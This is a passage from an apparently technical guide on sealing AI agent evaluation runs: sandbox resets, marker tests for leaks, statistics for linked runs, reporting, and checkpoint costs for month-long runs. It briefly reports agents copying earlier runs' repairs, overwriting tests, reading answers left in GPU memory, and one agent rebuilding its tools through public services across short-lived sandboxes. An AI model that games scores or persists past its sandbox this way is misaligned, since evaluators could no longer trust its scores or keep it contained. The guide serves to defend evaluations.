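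Cleaning a sandbox requires knowing what changed. The usual commands for restoring a project, `git reset` and `git clean`, work only on the repository, so they miss installed packages, files in the home directory and running processes. Similarly, the service in *Scientific Agents* cleared only the working directory during a reset.

Sandman is more careful. When it creates a sandbox, it records a baseline of the repository, installed packages, system and home directories, environment variables, time zone and processes. After each use, it either restores that baseline or deletes the sandbox. It uses each sandbox at most eight times, and retires it early if one of its verdicts contradicts an earlier one.

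How well this works depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, only 8 of 64,199 checks required a new sandbox. On SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training, 23.7% did, often because the tests had rebuilt files. The check covers only what is in the baseline, which Yan and colleagues chose by observing what graders changed, so a sandbox that passes may still have changed in other ways. They reuse only scoring sandboxes. An agent can change far more than a test suite does, so the same baseline would protect an agent's sandbox less well.

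Reuse may not save much either. The median check took between 0.23 and 0.51 seconds, while creating a sandbox took about 4 seconds if the machine already had the image and 17 if it didn't. Reuse reduced the number of new sandboxes by 29%, but the reused ones stood idle between jobs. When the researchers replayed eight recorded workloads, creating each scoring sandbox on demand, which is now Sandman's default, used the least total sandbox time.

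Evaluators who can't wait for a new sandbox can prepare unused ones in advance. In Yan and colleagues' training runs, this cut the typical wait for a scoring sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but reserved about two and a half times as much processor time. For evaluations, this is a better way to save time than cleaning a used sandbox, because a prepared sandbox is as clean as any other new one. Restoring a snapshot can be even faster.

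| | Destroy and replace | Clean and reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Changes on the sandbox's disk | All removed | Removed if the baseline covers them |
| Background processes in the sandbox | Ended | Ended if the cleanup finds them |
| Effects on outside services | Remain | Remain |
| If the reset fails | An extra sandbox keeps running | The next run may start with old state |

Neither method affects anything outside the sandbox. Casheekar and Tangirala mention an incident, described by OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which an agent used public services and rebuilt its tools across a series of short-lived sandboxes. Even if each new sandbox started clean, the agent could continue its earlier work.

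### When a reset or setup fails

A harness that can't prepare a clean sandbox might reuse an old one or run the agent directly on the host, and the run would still produce a normal-looking score. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for comparing agents, prevents this with a strict isolation setting. The run stops if sandbox setup fails or the harness can't prepare the full pool of sandboxes. A missing result is better than one from an unknown starting state because evaluators can see that it is missing and repeat the run.

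Yan and colleagues found that all six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing network access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. Sandman now accepts that label only if it also installs the blocking rules.

If an attempt fails in an isolated sandbox, the harness can discard the sandbox and retry automatically. AlphaDiana doesn't automatically retry attempts that update a shared memory, because the failed attempt may already have changed what the retry would read. For the same reason, it runs those attempts one at a time. When it does retry, the new attempt keeps the original's identifier, so the report doesn't count it as an additional sample.

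### The open-effects record

If an agent requests a refund, an ordinary log shows the request but may not show whether the refund went through. Casheekar and Tangirala propose a separate list, the open-effects record, for anything a run started or created that may still matter after the endpoint. The harness adds an entry when the agent takes the action, then updates it at the endpoint and after each attempt to check, cancel or remove the effect.

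Here is an invented entry for the refund task, in which runs 7 and 8 use the same shop account:

| Field | At the endpoint | After a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Run and task | Run 7, refund task | Same |
| Initiating event | Action 12, at 14:02:10: refund order 1042 | Same |
| Resource and controller | Refund queue, controlled by the test shop | Same |
| Observation handle | Job r-318 | Same |
| Effect status | Pending | Succeeded |
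| Possible transition | Success or rejection | None |
| Cross-run scope | Account also used by run 8 | Same |
| Verification | Shop's reply at 14:02:15 | Shop's reply at 14:03:30 |
| Analysis disposition | Unresolved | Run 7's result is final; run 8 waits for a verified reset |

The observation handle lets the harness query the shop about the job directly instead of relying on the agent's description. Keeping the status separate from the disposition prevents a decision about analysis from being mistaken for the completion of a job. Evaluators may treat runs 7 and 8 as one connected unit in their analysis, for example, while a refund is still pending.

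Most entries in the record can come from the software that passes the agent's actions to its tools. That software records a refund request, but it may miss a job that a script started three commands later. Process monitors and the services' logs can catch some of what it misses, and the agent can report more. An empty record doesn't prove that nothing is open. In a coding task with no network, the record may need only one line confirming that the processes ended and the harness deleted the container. An agent on the live web can create accounts and pages that nobody thought to monitor, so evaluators should state which systems the record covers.

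## Testing the seal and counting the runs

A route between runs can stay open even when the procedures for starting, separating and ending them look correct. Evaluators can test for open routes with little compute by running scripts in place of the agent, then check the agents' results for signs of leakage. If some runs are linked, evaluators have to decide what to do with those runs' scores and how much evidence the whole set provides.

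### Comparing starting states

The image digest identifies the image that the harness loaded, but a start script or a leftover process may have changed the sandbox since then. The harness should therefore also hash the files inside the running sandbox, just before the agent would get its first instruction:

```sh
find / -xdev -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z \
  | xargs -0 sha256sum | sha256sum
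```

This command sorts the files, hashes each one, and then hashes the resulting list. The `-xdev` option keeps the search on the sandbox's own disk, so attached folders need a separate check. The command also ignores permissions, file dates, environment variables and running processes, which evaluators can compare as plain lists. Some differences are normal. For example, Docker writes each container's own hostname to a file, so evaluators have to exclude that file by name.

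Sandboxes on an unused machine will probably all match, because nothing has had a chance to change them. It is more informative to compare them after other runs have used the same machine, caches and services. If a share $q$ of sandboxes start in the wrong state at random, the chance that $n$ of them all match is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 1%, 300 sandboxes would all match about 5% of the time, but 30 would all match 74% of the time. A few dozen matching hashes are therefore weak evidence against an occasional fault. Hashing most images takes so little compute that the harness can do it before every run.

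Services outside the sandbox need a separate comparison. Evaluators can export a test shop's database before a run and again after the reset, and look for differences. Gyori, Shi and colleagues (2015), in *Reliable Testing*, built a tool that makes a similar check for software tests, comparing shared memory and files before and after each test. Across 6,105 tests in 26 Java projects, the tool reported 324 that had changed something, and the researchers judged 194 of these to matter. Evaluators can expect some differences that don't matter too, from things like log entries and last-login dates.

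This comparison can reveal a change before it does any harm. Gyori and colleagues describe a test in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, that altered a shared folder name and never restored it. No other test used the name at the time, but developers later added one that did. The new test began to fail occasionally when a new version of Java changed the order in which the tests ran. The same could happen when evaluators add new tasks to an old service.

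### Planting markers

A marker is a random string, long enough that it won't turn up by chance. A script in run A plants it by one route, and a script in run B looks for it. Each route gets a different marker, so evaluators can tell which route a marker took to run B.

| Route | What run A plants | What to check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox disk | Files in the working, home and temporary folders, and a git commit | All files in run B, and `git log --all` | After A |
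| Package cache | A tiny package with the marker in its name | Whether run B can install it | During and after A |
| Harness response cache | A request to a stand-in program that gives a new random reply each time | Whether the same request in run B gets A's reply | During and after A |
| Web service | A record, such as an order | Everything run B's account can see | During and after A |
| Agent memory | A note | The notes that run B's session loads | During and after A |
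| Network between sandboxes | A small web server that returns the marker | Whether run B can read it, given A's address | During A |
| Leftover process | A job that keeps writing the marker | Run B's process list and files | After A |
| Public internet | A request to a server that the evaluators own | That server's log | During A |

The scripts should go through the real harness, with the usual number of workers and the usual reset, because containers started by hand may have different settings from the ones the harness creates. It is also worth killing run A halfway through and checking its replacement for the marker, because error handling often uses different code from an ordinary reset.

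The test needs two controls. In the first, run A does everything except plant the marker. If run B still reports finding it, the search is faulty and may be matching its own command. In the second, the evaluators deliberately open a route between the runs, such as by attaching the same writable folder to both sandboxes. If run B misses the marker there, its other clean results are not evidence that the runs are isolated.

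Markers don't detect competition for resources. Evaluators can test for that by having run A use as much memory and disk capacity as its limits allow while run B does a fixed calculation. They then compare run B's time and errors with those from a repeat in which run A is idle.

A marker that reaches run B proves that a route is open, but a missing marker doesn't prove that every route is closed. An agent might try an address or a format that the script didn't. Some leaks appear only when a disk is full or a service is slow, and a late write may arrive after run B has stopped looking. The script also tests only the routes listed in the inventory. It can't detect an answer left in the image, because every run starts with that answer instead of receiving it from another run.

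### Polluters and victims

Programmers have a similar problem with software tests, which should give the same results in any order but sometimes don't. Shi, Lam and colleagues (2019), in *iFixFlakies*, define the roles that tests can play:

- A victim passes when it runs alone but fails after a polluter, which has changed something the victim depends on.
- A brittle test fails when it runs alone but passes after a state-setter, which has put something it needs in place.
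- A cleaner undoes a polluter's change, so a victim that runs after both of them passes.

If a run of the login task fills a shared disk and the next run can't save its repair, the first run is a polluter and the second is its victim. If a run instead leaves its repaired file behind and a later run passes only because of that file, the earlier run is a state-setter and the later one is brittle. Shi and colleagues examined 110 order-dependent tests and found that 100 were victims and 10 were brittle. Brittle runs may be more common in agent evaluations because an agent, unlike an ordinary test, can search for useful leftovers.

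Brittle tests can hide real faults. *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) describes two tests of an Apache library that should have exposed a bug. Both passed because earlier tests always happened to set a value that would otherwise have been missing, and the bug survived for three years.

Ten tests can run in about 3.6 million orders, so nobody can try every order of a large suite. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a test is order-dependent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But most dependencies are simple. Of the 96 order-dependent tests that Zhang's team collected from public bug reports, at least 82% gave a different result when run alone or with one other test.

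They also compared ways of searching, using 4,176 tests that programmers had written for four Java programs.

| Method | Order-dependent tests found |
|---|---|
| Run the suite once in reverse | 21 |
| Run each test alone | 23 |
| Try 10 random orders | 21 |
| Try 100 random orders | 24 |
| Try 1,000 random orders | 29 |

Four of the 29 tests failed only after two other tests had run in a particular order. Trying every pair of tests would have missed these four, and it didn't finish within a day for the program with the most tests. *Systematically Producing Test Orders to Detect Order-Dependent Flaky Tests* (2023) points out that random orders aren't guaranteed to find every case, so there may be more than 29.

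None of these methods runs the same test twice in a row, but evaluators often repeat a task. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Preempting Flaky Tests via Non-Idempotent-Outcome Tests*, repeated tests without resetting the environment and found 361 that passed the first time and failed the second. One test counted attempts and expected a total of four. It never reset the counter, so on the second run the total was eight. Of the 223 Java tests they found, 87% neither affected nor depended on any other test in their suite, so changing the test order wouldn't have revealed them.

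All this work assumes that a test gives the same result whenever it runs in the same order, which isn't true of an agent. Evaluators can avoid this problem by replaying the recorded commands of a real run, doing the usual reset, and then running one of two scripts. The first script applies the reference solution, which should always pass. If it fails, the earlier run may have left something harmful behind. The second script does nothing. If it passes a task that it fails in a fresh sandbox, the earlier run's work has probably survived the reset.

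The comparison with a fresh sandbox matters because some tasks reward doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks. Those tasks ask for changes that the rules forbid. The script that does nothing won't find a repair hidden in git history.

If the reference solution fails after a long series of runs, evaluators can use binary search to look for the polluter. They replay half of the earlier runs, see whether the failure returns, and continue with whichever half causes it. Finding one polluter among 64 runs takes about six steps. Shi and colleagues automated a version of this search that can also handle a combination of polluters. Their tool first runs the suspected victim alone ten times to check that its result is stable, which showed that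 one test in their data wasn't order-dependent after all.

### Looking for leaks in real results

Scripts can't show whether agents use an open route, so evaluators should also examine the real scores. If every batch runs the tasks in the same order, evaluators can't separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the tasks, so the harness should shuffle the order for each batch and record it.

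Suppose five of ten runs of the login task succeed, and they are the last five. If order made no difference, this would happen once in 252 times. It would be suspicious if only one task were tested, but among 500 tasks with five successes each, about two would show it by chance. Evaluators should therefore add up the difference in successes between early and late runs over all tasks. They should then shuffle the order labels within each task thousands of times and count how often the shuffled total is at least as large as the observed one.

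Late runs may improve for reasons other than leaks between runs, such as an update to the agent software or a less busy model server. Holding back a random set of tasks until the end helps to tell these causes apart from leaked solutions. If late runs improve only on tasks that other runs have already tried, leaked solutions are a likely explanation. If they improve equally on the new tasks, something else has probably changed, or the runs are sharing something more general, such as installed packages.

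To test whether simultaneous runs interfere with each other, evaluators can randomly assign each run to its own machine or a crowded one, with both groups running during the same hours. They should compare errors and installation times as well as scores. An installation that takes two seconds instead of the usual minute is a clearer sign of a shared cache than a small change in the success rate.

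Scores alone reveal only large leaks. With 100 early runs and 100 late ones at a success rate near 50%, the difference in success rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so it has to reach about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. With 1,000 runs in each group, it still has to reach more than 4 points. Finding no difference in a small evaluation is therefore much weaker evidence that the seal holds than passing a good set of marker tests.

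### How much correlated runs are worth

In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. Three independent runs would all succeed about 42% of the time, since $0.75^3 \approx 0.42$. If the three runs always succeed or fail together, as copies from a response cache do, all three would succeed 75% of the time.

The correlation $r$ measures how closely the results of two runs in the same group agree. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always give the same result. Most linked runs fall somewhere in between. At a success rate of 50% and $r = 0.2$, two runs in a group agree 60% of the time, compared with 50% for independent runs.

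Suppose $n$ runs fall into equal groups of $m$, such as the runs on each machine, with no links between groups. If $p$ is the success rate, one run's result has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The total for a group has a variance of

$$m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,r\,p(1-p).$$

The second term comes from the pairs of runs within the group and vanishes if they are independent. Adding up the $n/m$ groups and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the measured success rate, and hence the effective number of runs:

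$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,[1+(m-1)r], \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

For 100 runs in groups of 10 with $r = 0.2$, the divisor is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, so the 100 runs count as about 36 independent runs. At a 50% success rate, the standard error grows from 5.0 to 8.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval widens from about ±10 points to about ±16.

Adding runs on the same machines helps little. A group can never count as more than $1/r$ independent runs, which is five in this example. Raising the total from 100 runs to 1,000 on the same ten machines would increase the effective number of runs only from 36 to 48. Spreading the original 100 runs over fifty machines, two to each, would raise it to 83.

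Evaluators can estimate $r$ from how much success rates vary between groups. With groups of ten runs and a 50% success rate, the standard deviation between groups should be about 16 points if the runs are independent and 26 points if $r$ is 0.2. Every group needs a similar mix of tasks, because a group with easy tasks will do well even without a leak. An estimate from ten groups is rough, so it is better to report the standard error for several plausible values of $r$ than for just one.

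The formula widens the margin of error but doesn't change the score, so if most runs copied an earlier repair, the average is still too high. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment with delayed writes, counting linked runs as pairs reduced 400 observations to 200, but the 150 altered results remained.

### After finding a leak

Evaluators should first close the route and identify which runs it could have affected. An agent's transcript may show that it opened another run's file, but it probably won't show that a package was already installed or that a service was slow. Evaluators then have three main options, each of which can bias the result.

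Discarding the affected runs doesn't bias the score if the leak reached them at random. Suppose the agent copied an earlier repair in 20 of 100 runs and passed all 20, and it passed 40 of the other 80. The raw score is 60%, and discarding the 20 runs gives 50%. But perhaps the agent looked for help in those runs because it was stuck, and would have passed only four of them alone. The correct score would then be 44%, so discarding the runs would overstate the agent's ability.

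Counting all 20 as failures gives 40%, which is probably too harsh, because agents may succeed without the leak, as they did on most of the BrowseComp questions that Anthropic repeated. If the leak didn't affect the other 80 runs, the score without it lies between 40% and 60%, apart from random variation. Casheekar and Tangirala accept such a range if every value in it leads to the same conclusion. This range would support a claim that the agent solves at least a third of the tasks, but not that it solves half.

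**Rerunning them** avoids this problem if the evaluators repeat every run the leak could have affected, whatever its result. People are more likely to investigate surprising results, so they may be tempted to rerun only those. With a true success rate of 50%, repeating only the failures would raise the expected score to 75%, and repeating only the successes would lower it to 25%. The reruns should also use the same model and server as before. If either has changed, the evaluators should also repeat some unaffected runs to measure the difference.

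**Treating linked runs as one unit** keeps all the data and gives a more accurate margin of error, but it doesn't remove the leak's effect on the average. It is the right choice when the evaluation is meant to measure an agent that builds on its earlier work. Otherwise, the result doesn't measure what the evaluators intended.

If the leak passes only from earlier runs to later ones, the first run in each group is still clean. Ten groups of ten runs would then provide ten clean runs, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points at a 50% success rate. Ten runs are too few for a precise score, but enough to reveal a very large bias in the other 90.

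Whichever method they choose, evaluators should apply the same rule to every model in a comparison and publish the original scores beside the corrected ones.

### What to report

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* includes three items about the environment: "residual data or state are fully cleared between runs", the agent has no access to the correct answers, and the setup doesn't change over time.

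BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, failed the item on clearing state. It neither made its database read-only nor restored it between runs, so one agent's query could alter the data for the next. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, cleared its state but failed the item on access to answers because agents could overwrite the tests. The item on clearing state can also cover problems that aren't leaks between runs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast GPU code. It left correct answers in the GPU's memory, where an agent could read them even if no other agent had run before.

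An evaluation can pass the checklist without being sealed. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified a pass on access to answers because agents couldn't reach the host's files, but the benchmark's images contained the later commits with the fixes. Readers therefore need to know what the evaluators tested as well as what they intended.

The checklist also covers reporting, with items such as confidence intervals, the estimated effect of known flaws, and the score of an agent that does nothing. SWE-bench Verified, tau-bench and WebArena all lacked a measure of statistical significance. Casheekar and Tangirala add that a report should specify what counts as one observation, what ends a run, what can continue afterwards, and what evidence shows that runs are separate.

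Here is how a report on the login task might cover these points, with invented results:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit and number of runs | 100 runs, each counted separately, in ten groups by machine |
| Starting state | Manifest and image digests published; file hashes matched in all 100 runs |
| Shared resources | Read-only package folder and one model server; no network in the sandbox |
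| Order and overlap | Random order, with up to five runs at once on each machine |
| End of a run | All processes stopped before scoring; no outside services to settle |
| Marker tests | Six routes, 50 pairs of runs each; no markers found, and the deliberately opened route detected every time |
| Tests on real results | Late runs scored 3 points higher than early ones, with a standard error of 10 |
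| Missing and repeated runs | Two crashed and the harness repeated both, under a rule set in advance |
| Uncertainty | 50% success; standard error 5.0 points if runs are independent, 8.4 if $r = 0.2$ |
| Not tested | Timing effects through the shared model server |

The entry on real results makes clear that the test could detect little, because a standard error of 10 points would hide quite a large leak. The last row shows where a leak could still be, and so which claims readers should treat with more caution.

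## What sealing costs when a run lasts a month

Most of the runs described so far take minutes or hours, so evaluators who find a leak can discard and repeat the affected runs. Repeating a month-long run takes another month and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Everything outside the sandbox also has more time to change during a long run.

### How long runs last

Most benchmarks stop an agent within a day. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of command-line tasks, allows 90 minutes, and runs by 17 agents averaged 88.9 minutes and 9.8 million tokens. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) allows runs of up to eight hours and reports the same limit for the latest release of Terminal-Bench. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) ran five models for 12 hours, three times each, on 134 tasks. Because resources were limited, its 28-hour results cover only 80 tasks and four models, and its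 72-hour results only 18 tasks and two models.

Runs of a week or more are mostly demonstrations. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani) describes Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a vending business in an office for a month. In January 2026, Fortune reported that Cursor had built a web browser with a swarm of agents, and noted that running such swarms for days or weeks is expensive.

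Month-long runs can contain very different amounts of work. The AI Village project gives its agents a new goal every one to four weeks but runs them for only four hours each weekday, so an 80-hour goal takes four weeks. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It may wait two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods, and it works only in short bursts in between.

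*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) measures a run's length in tokens rather than elapsed time, because elapsed time includes delays from the model server and the scoring program, and several agents can do more work than one in the same time. Evaluators should report calendar time, the agent's working time and tokens. Model fees depend on the number of tokens, and sandbox rental depends on how many hours the sandbox is on. The outside world keeps changing as calendar time passes, even while the agent is waiting.

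### Which costs grow with length

Once per task, evaluators list the shared resources, pin the image, choose the network rules and test the seal with markers. For each run, they create a sandbox, check its files, score the results and delete everything. Rental, model fees, checkpoints and network logs add to the cost every hour. Each repeat run requires the same per-run work and hourly spending, including a private copy of any service the agent can change.

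If $F$ is the cost per task, $S$ the fixed cost per run, $h$ the cost per hour, $T$ the length in hours and $n$ the number of runs, the total is

$$C = F + n(S + hT).$$

*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a collection of benchmarks, or about $35 an hour. Adding an assumed 50 cents an hour for the sandbox brings $h$ to about $36. Suppose the work done once per task costs $1,000 and each run has fixed costs of $10. Five one-hour runs then cost $1,230, and the once-per-task work makes up 81% of that. Five 720-hour runs cost about $130,650, and the same work makes up less than 1%. Evaluators who pin images loosely to save effort therefore save almost nothing on a month-long run.

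Most of $h$ is the cost of running the agent, sealed or not. The part due to sealing grows with the length of the run, and so does the chance that the seal fails. An agent that sends 100 network requests an hour sends 72,000 in a month. If the recording lacks one response in 10,000, about seven of those requests go unanswered.

Interference from other runs that is too rare to matter in ordinary evaluations can also become likely over a month. If a run has a 0.1% chance of being disturbed in each hour, independently of the other hours, the chance of at least one disturbance in 720 hours is 51%.

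### How to save a running sandbox

An image restores only the starting state, so a machine failure on day 20 would cost 20 days of work. Checkpoints limit the loss. *PLANARIAN*, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a system for saving and restoring agents' sandboxes. It makes a checkpoint as follows:

1. It waits for current commands and requests to outside services to finish, and holds back new ones.
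2. It freezes every process in the sandbox.
3. It saves the processes' memory and details such as which files they have open.
4. It takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the disk.
5. It notes how far the agent has got in its sequence of requests to outside services.
6. If every part succeeded, it marks the checkpoint as valid. Then it lets the processes continue.

If an agent trains a model for ten hours with a single command, the system has to wait until the training ends to make a checkpoint. The agent can avoid this by starting the training as a background process, which the system can freeze at any time.

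The disk and memory have to come from the same moment. If a harness copies the disk at noon and the memory a minute later, and a database in the sandbox writes 50 records in between, the restored database would continue as if those records were on the disk, and could damage its own files. If the memory is older than the disk, files may instead contain changes that the programs' memory doesn't reflect. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), another system for saving sandboxes, therefore restores the disk first and lets the processes continue only when both parts are in place.

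The conversation with the model has to match the restored sandbox too. If the harness restores Tuesday's sandbox but keeps Wednesday's conversation, the agent remembers work that no longer exists. Planarian does this on purpose and notifies the agent, so that the agent can learn from failed attempts. In the platform game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier states this way scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't, and in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft it scored 1.4 times as much. An evaluation that restores a run after a machine failure should therefore cut the conversation back to the checkpoint, or the agent gets a second attempt with knowledge of the first.

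Even saving checkpoints can affect a score. When Guo and colleagues saved the game after each step but never restored it, the agent scored higher than it did without saves. They added this test because saving can change the timing of the game's frames. Every run in a comparison should have the same checkpoint schedule, whether or not a machine fails.

Evaluators also have to decide in advance which failures justify a restore. If a power cut stops the machine, restoring the run is fair. If the agent fills the memory and crashes its own sandbox, a restore gives it another chance that it would not have had without checkpoints.

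### How fast the methods are

Dong and colleagues timed several ways to save and restore a sandbox during searches for SWE-bench repairs. E2B and CubeSandbox, which the researchers ran on their own server, save a whole virtual machine.

| Method | Average save | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then repeat the agent's commands | 313 ms, once at the start | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
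| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

The method has no saved memory, so it must rerun earlier commands, which is slow. Rerunning them took about half of the 14.2 seconds, and restarting the agent's program and loading its data took most of the rest. In a month-long run, rerunning the commands could take as long as running them did the first time.

DeltaBox is faster because little changes between steps. On average, a step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox saves the disk state by making the current layer read-only and putting a new one on top. It saves the memory state by creating a frozen copy of the agent's process that shares all unchanged memory with the original. It does this while the agent waits for the model, so this doesn't delay the agent. It writes a second copy to disk in the background.

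These tests involved about 26 checkpoints per search and paths at most 15 steps deep, so the speeds don't directly apply to a month-long run. The 1.86 ms restore uses the frozen process, which is lost if the machine fails. DeltaBox can restore from its copy on disk in 9.29 ms, but after a machine failure evaluators would first have to move that copy to a working machine. DeltaBox saves only the project's folder and the agent's processes, so any software the agent had installed elsewhere would have to be saved separately.

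Each save that follows a change to the disk also adds a layer, and the Linux filesystem that DeltaBox extends allows only 500. A busy agent saved once a minute would reach that limit in 8 hours and 20 minutes. Saving every two hours would add 360 layers in a month, which is under the limit, but finding a file takes longer as layers accumulate.

Planarian also saves only what has changed. The kernel marks each part of memory that a program alters, and the next checkpoint copies only the marked parts. After an ordinary restore, every part is marked, so the next save copies everything. Planarian avoids this by clearing the marks before the program resumes. In a test with 8 GB of data, its second save was 74 times as fast as a full save for memory and 231 times as fast for files. Its first save after a restore was 11 times as fast as with the standard incremental method.

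When Guo and colleagues replayed nine system-administration tasks with a save after every command, Planarian's incremental saves added 1% to the completion time and full saves added 20%. On 16 software-building tasks, Planarian added less than 3% and full saves added 59%. These tasks were short too. Over a month, a long chain of incremental saves becomes a risk, because restoring the last one requires the earlier ones. Planarian limits the chain by making a new full save after a set number of incremental ones. Evaluators should keep a few of these full saves on another machine.

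### The time budget for 720 hours

In Dong and colleagues' test, E2B paused the sandbox for 1.072 seconds for each incremental save. At one save per minute, the pauses would add up to 12.9 hours over a 720-hour month, or 1.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues also cite E2B's own figure of about 4 seconds per GiB of memory, so saving 8 GiB would take 32 seconds. Doing so every hour would take 6.4 hours, or 0.9% of the month.

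Saving less often reduces the pauses but increases the work lost in a failure. Suppose a save takes $c$, the time between saves is $\tau$, and the machine fails once every $M$ on average. A failure loses half an interval on average, so the share of time lost is about

$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}.$$

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

$$\tau = \sqrt{2cM},$$

a formula that the engineer John Young published in 1974. With a 32-second save and one failure every ten days, $\tau$ is about 7,400 seconds, or just over two hours. With a 1.072-second save, it is about 23 minutes. The table assumes three failures in the month and leaves out the time needed to notice a failure and start another machine.

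| Schedule | Pauses | Lost work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.072 s every minute | 12.9 hours | 1.5 minutes | 12.9 hours |
| 1.072 s every 23 minutes | 0.6 hours | 0.6 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 32 s every hour | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 32 s every two hours | 3.2 hours | 3.0 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 32 s every day | 0.3 hours | 36.0 hours | 36.3 hours |

An interval near the best one is good enough, since saving every hour instead of every two adds only 1.7 hours. Saving once a day adds much more. The pause times are upper estimates, because the agent would have spent part of that time waiting for the model anyway. If the task has a time limit, the harness should stop the clock during each save.

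A harness that has saved the model's responses can recover much of the lost work after the restore by rerunning the recorded commands, as long as each command gives the same result as before.

### The bill

O'Shei's figures imply model fees of about $35 an hour, or about $25,500 for 720 hours. A second estimate uses the token counts in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. An agent that used 9.8 million tokens every 88.9 minutes would use about 4.8 billion in a month. O'Shei gives Fable 5.2's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If 1% of the tokens are output, the bill is about $40,000 without a prompt cache, and about $9,000 if 90% of the tokens come from the cache at a tenth of the input price. This is only a rough guide because the benchmark's agents used various models.

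Teams of agents cost far more. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens from a research model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the output alone would have cost an outside customer about $300,000, or $27,000 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

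Rental and storage are small by comparison. At the assumed 50 cents an hour, a sandbox costs $360 for the month. Saving the full 8 GiB of memory every two hours would produce 2,880 GiB, which would cost $288 a month to keep if storage costs 10 cents per GiB. Keeping only the last two saves and one from each day reduces this to about 256 GiB and $26. The daily copies let evaluators go back to day 11 if they discover on day 25 that something went wrong on day 12. The 6.2 hours lost to pauses and failures would cost about $220 at $36 an hour. Altogether, checkpoints add around 1% to the cost of running this agent.

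A sandbox service may also limit how long one sandbox can stay open. With a 24-hour limit, a 30-day run has to move to a new sandbox 29 times. If saving, copying and restoring take two minutes per move, the moves take about an hour in total, a small fraction of the run. But the new machine may have a different kernel or processor, and some memory checkpoints won't restore on it. Network connections may also break, and a background program may treat that as an error. Evaluators should test several moves before the run begins and record each new machine in the log. If only some runs move, differences between runs may come from the moves.

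When an agent mostly waits, the harness can save money by storing its sandbox, shutting it down for the three weeks before a delivery, and restoring it when the goods arrive. But the restored sandbox's information about the world is then three weeks old.

### What money doesn't solve

Even a run that starts from a fully pinned state can depend on things that change during the run. For example, access tokens and certificates expire. The harness can renew them, but restoring a week-old checkpoint also restores the old ones, so the harness has to renew them again after every restore.

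Security updates are also harder to postpone for a month than for an hour. Evaluators can update the host without changing the image, but this usually requires restarting the machine, so they may need to checkpoint the run and move it to another machine.

Evaluators have the least control over a hosted model. The provider may change the servers, slow the service or withdraw the model. In *EdgeBench*'s 12-hour runs, GPT-5.4 became less available in the second half of the experiment, which may partly explain why its scores differed from the forecast. If the provider withdraws a model on day 20, the evaluators can't finish the run with it, and if they switch to its successor, the result measures a combination of two models. An open-weight model on the evaluators' own machines avoids this, though it may be less capable.

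The web also changes during a month-long run. A supplier may raise its price after the agent has placed an order, as Prakash notes, and agents have to handle changes like this in ordinary use. But a software project may also publish the fix that the agent is working on, which is an undeclared input that a run ending a week earlier wouldn't get.

Checkpoints can't undo effects outside the sandbox. Suppose the harness saves the sandbox at noon, the agent orders 500 bolts at 12:30, and the machine fails at 1:00. After a restore, the agent has no record of the order and may place it again. Prakash describes durable execution, which records the result of each step that involves the outside world. When the program restarts, it skips completed steps and uses the recorded results. This prevents the second order unless the machine failed after the supplier accepted the first one but before the harness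 recorded it. In that case, the harness has to check with the supplier.

Planarian can reverse some database changes. It sits between the agent and the database, saves the old contents of each row before the agent changes it, and restores them in reverse order when the agent returns to a checkpoint. On 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the completion time. Planarian rejects requests it can't reverse, which may rule out a legitimate solution. It also assumes nobody else is using the same part of the database. No system can reverse an email that somebody has read. The harness could hold messages until the next checkpoint, but with checkpoints two hours apart, a reply that used to take a minute could take two hours.

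### Simulated time

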